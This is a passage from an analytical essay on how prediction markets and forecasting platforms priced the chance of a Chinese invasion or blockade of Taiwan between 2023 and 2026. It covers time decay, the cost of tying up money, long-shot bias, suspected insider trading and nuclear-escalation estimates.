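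By contrast, the forecast annual rate of a blockade up to 2030 rose from about 7% in December 2024 to nearly 12% in November 2025. But the number of forecasters on the Metaculus question also grew, from only 56 to 90, so the newcomers could have caused much of the increase.

Forecasts in December 2024 implied that the annual rate for an invasion would fall from 5.6% before 2030 to 2.8% in the five years after, which suggests that forecasters saw the late 2020s as more dangerous. The rate for a blockade hardly changed, at 6.9% before 2030 and 6.5% after.

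### Military drills

The PLA's large exercises between 2022 and 2024 had little visible effect on the forecasts whose dates are known. China staged drills in April 2023, and by August the RAND crowd's forecast was 0.35%. The RAND Forecasting Initiative rewrote the background to its question after the drills of May 2024, which Beijing described as "punishment" for the new Taiwanese president's inauguration speech. After another round of drills in October, Metaculus users still gave a blockade before the New Year a negligible chance. However, these forecasts date from weeks or months after the exercises ended, so they could have missed a brief rise.

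Polymarket had markets open on both an invasion and a blockade during the December 2025 drills, Justice Mission–2025. On 30 December, the second day of the drills, the PLA held ten hours of live firing around Taiwan to rehearse a blockade. Less than two weeks earlier, the United States had approved an $11.15 billion arms sale to Taiwan.

Polymarket's price for a blockade by June 2026 was 10% that day, according to Benzinga's *Will China Attack Taiwan In 2026?* (2025), down from 17% a month earlier and a high of 24% on 18 October. Time decay alone would have lowered the price from 17% only to about 15%, so traders had also become calmer over the month for some other reason. The PLA's blockade drill had not brought the price back to 17%, perhaps partly because the contract's rules exclude drills that do not stop foreign traffic. The price could still have moved by a few points between the 28th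 and the 30th.

The end-2026 invasion contract stood at 12% on the same day. It had almost exactly a year to run, so 12% was also its annual rate and is a convenient starting point for 2026.

### The news of 2026

Early in 2026, Xi removed Zhang Youxia, China's most senior general. The purge left only Xi and one other active member on the seven-seat commission that runs the armed forces. ICDS (2026), an Estonian defence institute, considered an attack unlikely while two men held so much responsibility. It also offered the opposite reading, that Xi may have removed Zhang for calling an immediate attack infeasible and preferring a target date of 2035 rather than 2027. Forecasters could therefore have either raised or lowered their estimates in response to the purge.

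The American war with Iran was similarly ambiguous. It used up missiles that the United States might need in the Pacific, but it showed how a campaign meant to be quick can drag on. The US intelligence agencies' annual assessment in March was a clearer reason to lower the forecasts. Improve the News' *Will there be a cross-strait Taiwan military crisis* (2026) quotes it as saying that Chinese leaders did not currently plan to invade in 2027, "nor do they have a fixed timeline for achieving unification". In mid-May, Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing.

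The price of the end-2026 contract was lower after these events, but the shorter time remaining could explain the fall without the summit or the intelligence assessment. Polymarket showed 7% on 14 May, or 7.5% before rounding. A constant annual rate of 12% implies about 7.7% with seven and a half months left. The same calculation gives mixed results for the other series.

| Forecast | Earlier level | Later level | Later level from time decay alone |
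|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, blockade by June 2026 | 17% (end of November 2025) | 10% (30 December 2025) | 15% |
| Polymarket, invasion by end of 2026 | 12% (30 December 2025) | 7% (24 April 2026) | 8.4% |
| Polymarket, invasion by end of 2026 | 12% (30 December 2025) | 7.5% (14 May 2026) | 7.7% |
| Polymarket, invasion by end of 2027 | 18% (15 May 2026) | 13% (29 July 2026) | 16% |
| Metaculus, invasion by 2028 | 20% (July 2025) | 10% (November 2025) | 17% |
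| Manifold, invasion before 2030 | 33% (November 2025) | 35% (April 2026) | 30% |

Between the drills and the summit, the end-2026 contract moved almost exactly as it would have if nothing had happened. This doesn't prove that traders ignored the news, since the purge might have pushed the price down and the war pushed it back up between the two readings. The contract did fall by 1.2 points in the week to 24 April, according to Orrery, a website that tracks Polymarket's prices, and time decay accounts for about 0.2 points of that.

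Commentary on these markets often claims more than the prices support. Value The Markets' *U.S. Missile Usage in Iran Raises Odds for China Invading Taiwan* says the war raised the odds, but the contract it discusses, for an invasion by 30 June, stood at 2.6 cents on $495 of trading. By the article's own estimate, $9,148 would have moved the price by five points. Miller (2026), in *Taiwan Invasion Market Holds Steady Following KMT Leader's China Visit*, found the June contract at 3% on 16 April and attributed its steadiness to the opposition leader's trip to China. A contract priced that low with ten weeks left usually changes little from day to day. Polymarket's *Will China invade Taiwan by June 30, 2026?* (2025) showed 2% in mid-May, and no invasion had occurred by the end of June.

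Manifold's price barely changed, from 33% in November 2025 to 32% in March 2026 and 35% in April, while the time left shrank by more than five months, so the implied annual rate rose from about 9% to about 11%. Over the same months, the annual rate implied by Polymarket's end-2026 contract held steady or dipped slightly. The two groups of traders therefore either interpreted the news differently or weren't responding to it. A play-money price like Manifold's can also stay the same because few users bother to correct it.

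In March 2026, Polymarket opened a contract on whether China would invade Taiwan by the end of 2027. In mid-May it traded at 18%, against 7.5% for the contract covering the period to the end of 2026. Together, the prices imply a chance of about 11% for an invasion during 2027 if none happens in 2026, which is almost the same as the annualized rate for the rest of 2026. If traders had believed that the PLA's 2027 readiness goal marked the start of a much more dangerous period, the gap between the two prices would have been wider.

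Traders also thought smaller clashes were unlikely. Polymarket's *China x Taiwan military clash before 2027?* stood at 11% on 13 May, even though an exchange of gunfire would have been enough for a Yes. An invasion would almost certainly involve such a clash, so only three or four percentage points of that price covered clashes short of an invasion.

The end-2027 price then fell to 13% by 29 July, according to Orrery, about three points further than time decay alone would have taken it. Trump had held back a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan since the Beijing summit, calling it a "negotiating chip", and traders may have thought this lowered the risk of a crisis. But the fall happened at some point in a ten-week period with plenty of other news, and only $574,200 had been traded on the contract by mid-May, when that period began.

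The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), a Reuters report of 1 October, cites current and former American officials who thought an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely. The purges had delayed the PLA's preparations, and its exercises had been smaller in 2025 than in previous years and had only partly recovered in 2026. Beijing also wanted to see whether Taiwan's 2028 election would produce a friendlier government. One official thought 2028 would become "pretty sporty" if the Democratic Progressive Party won again.

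A forecaster who accepts that account should lower the figure for the end of 2027 but has much less reason to change the one for 2030. The forecaster should first subtract the decline that comes from having less time left before the deadline. From the passage of time alone, the end-2027 contract would have fallen from 13% in late July to about 10% by 5 December 2026. The end-2026 contract would have fallen to just under 1% by then, at the rate implied in May.

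## Whether the numbers can be read as probabilities

Manifold's pre-2030 market resolves exactly as the matching Metaculus question does, so the two figures should be close. Manifold stood at 32% on 8 March 2026 and had reached 35% by 19 April. The nearest dated Metaculus figure for 2030 is 30%, from July 2025, and the shorter time remaining would alone have lowered it to about 25% by April. That suggests a gap of up to ten points.

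One likely reason is that traders gain little by correcting Manifold's price. Suppose the price is 35% and a user is sure that the true chance is 25%. A bet on No costs 65 mana and pays 100 if there is no invasion, so the user expects to get back 75 on average. That is a gain of less than 4% a year until 2030, in a play currency, and other bets on the site pay out sooner. Three AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude commented under the market that 10–15% was more defensible than 33%. Another bot, which favoured 15–20%, placed an order for only 40 mana. Trading between the March and April readings totalled only about 10,000 mana.

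### A consistency check

Metaculus's other questions make it possible to work out a 2030 figure for autumn 2025. In November, alongside casens's invasion question, the site showed a 13% chance that China would control at least half of Taiwan before 2030. Metaculus's *Will the People's Republic of China control at least half of Taiwan* (2024), a conditional version of that question linked to the 2030 invasion forecast, had a community prediction of 56% in October. A conditional forecast assumes that some other event does or does not happen, and the 56% isn't labelled to show which.

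The 56% is almost certainly the chance of Chinese control if China invades. If it were the chance without an invasion, the overall figure could be as low as 13% only if the chance of an invasion were at least 77%, far above any Metaculus forecast. The 56% is also close to the superforecasters' 2021 median of 57% for a Chinese victory in a war before 2026.

If China can gain control of Taiwan only by invading, the 13% chance of control before 2030 equals the chance of an invasion multiplied by the 56% chance that an invasion leads to control. The chance of an invasion is then 0.13 / 0.56, or about 23%. But Taiwan could also surrender under a blockade. If China has a 3% chance of gaining control given that it doesn't invade, the implied chance of an invasion falls to about 19%.

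Metaculus's forecast for an invasion by 2030 fell from 30% in July to 23% in November. The passage of time alone would have lowered it to about 28%, so 23% is a little low, but the forecast for an invasion by 2028 also fell that autumn. Combined with Metaculus's 10% for 2028, the 23% implies an annual rate of about 5% until the end of 2027 and 7.5% over the next two years. These forecasts are reasonably consistent, but they could still all be too high or too low. Manifold's forecast in November was ten points higher, at 33%.

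### Why a market price can exceed the true chance

Polymarket's end-2027 contract has the same deadline as Metaculus's "by 2028" forecast but defines invasion more broadly, also counting the seizure of an inhabited outlying island. Metaculus's 10% from November 2025 would have decayed to about 8% by mid-May 2026, when Polymarket's price was 18%. The difference in definition could explain the whole gap.

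The chance that China occupies Kinmen or Matsu could explain an even larger gap between the two invasion figures. In October 2025, Metaculus put the chance of this happening before 2028 at 38%, which would have fallen to about 30% by May as the time left shrank. A trader who believed that forecast would have found Yes shares cheap at 18 cents. Too few people contributed to the forecast to make it reliable, but the gap does not by itself prove that Polymarket traders overestimate the risk.

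A better reason to suspect overpricing is that traders have to tie up money until the deadline. Suppose that the true chance of an invasion is p, that T years remain and that a trader could earn a yearly return r elsewhere. Buying No then breaks even when the Yes price is

1 − (1 − p) / (1 + r)^T.

If a market has 18 months left, a trader who is certain that there will be no invasion and can earn 4% a year elsewhere has no reason to push the price of Yes below 5.7%. Buying No at 94.3 cents would earn only what the money would have earned anyway.

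A safe contract won't necessarily trade at 5.7%, because someone also has to hold the Yes shares, and that ties up money too. If the true chance is 5%, a buyer of Yes should pay no more than 4.7 cents, while buying No is worthwhile only if Yes costs more than 10.4 cents. Between those two prices, neither side has a financial reason to trade.

The table shows the largest correction this argument supports, assuming that buyers of No want a return of 4% a year and Polymarket pays them no interest.

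| Date in 2026 | Polymarket, end of 2027 | Polymarket after the correction | Metaculus's 10% after time decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 May | 18% | 13% | 8% |
| June | 15% | 10% | 7% |
| 29 July | 13% | 8% | 7% |

Polymarket offsets this cost by paying 4% a year on some long-running contracts. It calculates the reward hourly, using the current mid-price of a trader's Yes and No shares, and pays it daily. The end-2026 invasion contract earns the reward, and an earlier one carried the "Earn 4%" tag, according to Polyguana's *Will China invade Taiwan by March 31, 2026?*. Whether the end-2027 contract qualifies is unclear. If it does, a No share bought for 87 cents in late July would earn about 5 cents by the deadline, enough to cancel the correction for that date. However, Polymarket can change the rate or cap the payments at any time, so traders may not count on receiving the full amount.

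The prices of hopeless candidates suggest that the reward substantially lowers the prices of unlikely outcomes. In April, Struct's list of contracts with the reward showed Kim Kardashian trading at 0.6% to win the 2028 US presidential election. Without the reward, a candidate with no chance could have traded at around 9%, with about two and a half years left. Election prices are easier to push down than that of a single Taiwan contract, because Polymarket lets people who bet against several candidates recover some of their money early. Even so, the cost of tying up money probably adds little to the price of a contract that earns the reward.

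Another possible cause is long-shot bias, the tendency to pay too much for unlikely outcomes. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) cites research finding that Kalshi users slightly overestimate low probabilities. This bias matters most near a deadline. With 15 days left, Polyguana had the Taiwan contract for 31 March 2026 at about 1%, equivalent to more than 20% a year. The end-2026 contract implied an annual rate of only 10–12% that spring, at which a 15-day contract should cost about half a cent. Overpaying by half a cent would double the apparent risk on the 15-day contract but barely change it on one trading at 13 cents.

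Some buyers might knowingly overpay because they want insurance. A company with a factory in Taiwan could reasonably pay 15 cents for a share it thinks is worth 10 cents, since the payout would come when the factory was at risk. Wallets are pseudonymous, so nobody can measure this demand directly, but the end-2027 contract is too small for serious corporate insurance. In June, Struct listed 856 traders and about $130,000 in liquidity for it. The 25 latest entries, covering about 19 hours, had a median value of $15, and the largest was $178.

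With so little trading, the price can be too high or too low, and a few people can hold it in place. Two accounts with similar names, tiger11 and tiger555, made ten of the 13 purchases of Yes shares among those entries. On 29 July Orrery recorded a one-point fall over a day in which only $16,400 was traded, and advised treating the move as "low-confidence".

Doubt about getting paid should lower the price of Yes. A war over Taiwan might lead to a disputed result or disrupt the financial system that Polymarket depends on. If a trader puts the chance of an invasion at 15% but sees a one-in-five risk of not getting paid if it happens, a Yes share is worth 12 cents to that trader. With the same doubt, July's price of 13% would be consistent with a true chance of about 16%. If the cost of tying up money set the price instead, the true chance could be as low as 8%.

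### How far to trust unpaid forecasts

Metaculus users don't tie up money, so this problem doesn't inflate their forecasts. But they have less reason to keep a long-range forecast accurate, because a question about 2035 may not be scored for nine years. Forecasts that nobody has updated for months can still count. And people choose which questions to answer, so those who worry about Taiwan may be more likely to take part.

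A good forecaster who disagrees with the crowd also has limited influence on Metaculus, because the community prediction gives no extra weight to confidence or a good record. *Formosa*, an essay by McGuire and Ottinger on the catastrophic risks of an invasion, cites a 37% forecast for the next ten years from about 800 people. McGuire, who ranked 73rd out of 42,326 on Metaculus, thought that was a little high and preferred 25%. In a market, he could have backed that view with a larger bet.

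People also struggle to adjust forecasts for the length of time they cover. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues describe a well-replicated tendency to underestimate how fast risk accumulates in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Someone who considers a government aggressive may give much the same probability for the next five years as for the next 25. This may also explain why Metaculus's December 2024 forecasts implied a lower annual rate after 2030. Forecasters may have added too little for the extra five years, rather than expecting the danger to ease. At a constant annual rate, the 35% forecast for 2035 would have been about 44%.

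Little evidence exists on forecasts this long, and some of it comes from the same study. It scored predictions that specialists and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997, looking 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders, the closer parallel to Taiwan. Accuracy also fell faster at longer ranges on subjects where specialists had no advantage in the shorter-range forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the samples were small and the forecasters had little time to think. The result also doesn't rule out that both groups had some skill at predicting border changes.

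Superforecasters have a stronger record, but they earned it in a tournament where most questions closed within a year. That record is good evidence that they can weigh news without overreacting, but it is much less useful for judging whether a 20% forecast for a war in the next decade is too high or too low.

The record on Taiwan is not yet enough to distinguish forecasters who judged the risk correctly from those who underestimated it and were lucky. For example, anyone who had entered 1% on the first day of Metaculus's "by 2025" and 2023 invasion questions, and never changed it, would have earned a Baseline score of 98.6 on each and beaten the community both times.

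More questions resolving No would add little evidence about which probability is right. Suppose one forecaster thinks the risk of an invasion is 1% a year and another thinks it is 8%. The chance of no invasion from May 2022 to December 2026 is about 95% on the first view and 68% on the second. Someone who initially thought the two views equally likely should, after that period without an invasion, give the first only a 58% chance of being right. It would take about 31 years without an invasion to favour the lower estimate by ten to one.

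Counting more questions does not help much either, because they all resolved No for the same reason, which is that China neither invaded nor blockaded Taiwan. A monthly contract, a yearly contract and a Metaculus question that cover the same period provide essentially one observation. Even a long run of correct No forecasts would be weak evidence about 2035 if the risk rises after the PLA reaches its 2027 readiness goal.

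### Informed trading

Supporters of prediction markets argue that people with better information can profit from it and move the price closer to the truth. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a nonprofit, looked for signs of this in all 435,672 contracts that Polymarket settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026. It examined large long-shot bets, in which one wallet spent at least $2,500 within an hour at an average price of 35 cents or less. Overall, 14% of these bets won, but in military and defence contracts 52% did. If prices had been accurate, no more than about 35% of those military and defence bets should have won.

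The timing was also suspicious. During most of the last 12 hours before military contracts closed, winning long-shot bets outnumbered losing ones. Eight wallets made a total of $1.8 million from long-shot bets placed before the American strikes on Iran in June 2025.

As the study acknowledges, a high success rate doesn't prove insider trading, since traders may have underestimated the chance of military action. The bets also weren't independent. The strikes on Iran settled the contracts for Saturday, Sunday and Monday at once, so a single good guess could produce several wins.

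Sen (2026), in *Polymarket faces fresh insider trading scrutiny*, reports that a follow-up in August identified 152 wallets that had earned $8 million and won 97.2% of the time. That rate is less striking because the 152 came from a group of 556 that the researchers had picked partly for placing a winning long-shot bet.

If insiders are trading, their bets are most informative shortly before an attack, because insiders can't know about a decision that Xi has not yet made. A steady price on the end-2027 contract is therefore little reassurance about what Beijing will do next year. Insiders would also have less of an advantage in predicting an invasion of the main island, which would require preparations that satellites could see, than in predicting a surprise landing on a small island, which would give less public warning.

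A sudden jump in the price would still be hard to interpret. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* reports that professional traders appear to copy likely insiders. A few bets could therefore set off many more, whether the first bettors had inside information or only wanted to cause alarm. Causing alarm this way would cost little on a thinly traded contract.

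### From invasion risk to nuclear risk

People also use these forecasts as inputs to other estimates. McGuire multiplied three numbers to estimate the chance that an invasion of Taiwan would lead to nuclear war:

37% × 50% × 5% ≈ 0.9%.

The first number is the crowd's forecast of an invasion within ten years, the second is the chance that the United States would intervene, and the third is the chance that the resulting war with China would turn nuclear. McGuire and Ottinger describe the first two as based on community forecasts, but the 50% for intervention is McGuire's own estimate. Metaculus users put it at 62%, which would raise the result to 1.1%. Replacing only the invasion forecast with McGuire's own 25%, and keeping the original 50% for intervention, would lower the result to 0.6%.

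The 5% is the least certain of the three, and McGuire calls it a guess. For comparison, the essay cites estimates of 6.7% for the chance that an event like the Cuban missile crisis would escalate to nuclear war and about 1% for a conflict between India and Pakistan. Replacing the 5% with these estimates, while keeping the original 37% and 50%, gives 1.2% and 0.2%. The choice of estimate affects the result far more than whether the chance of an invasion is 25% or 37%. The calculation also leaves out any nuclear war that begins with a blockade or a fight over Kinmen.
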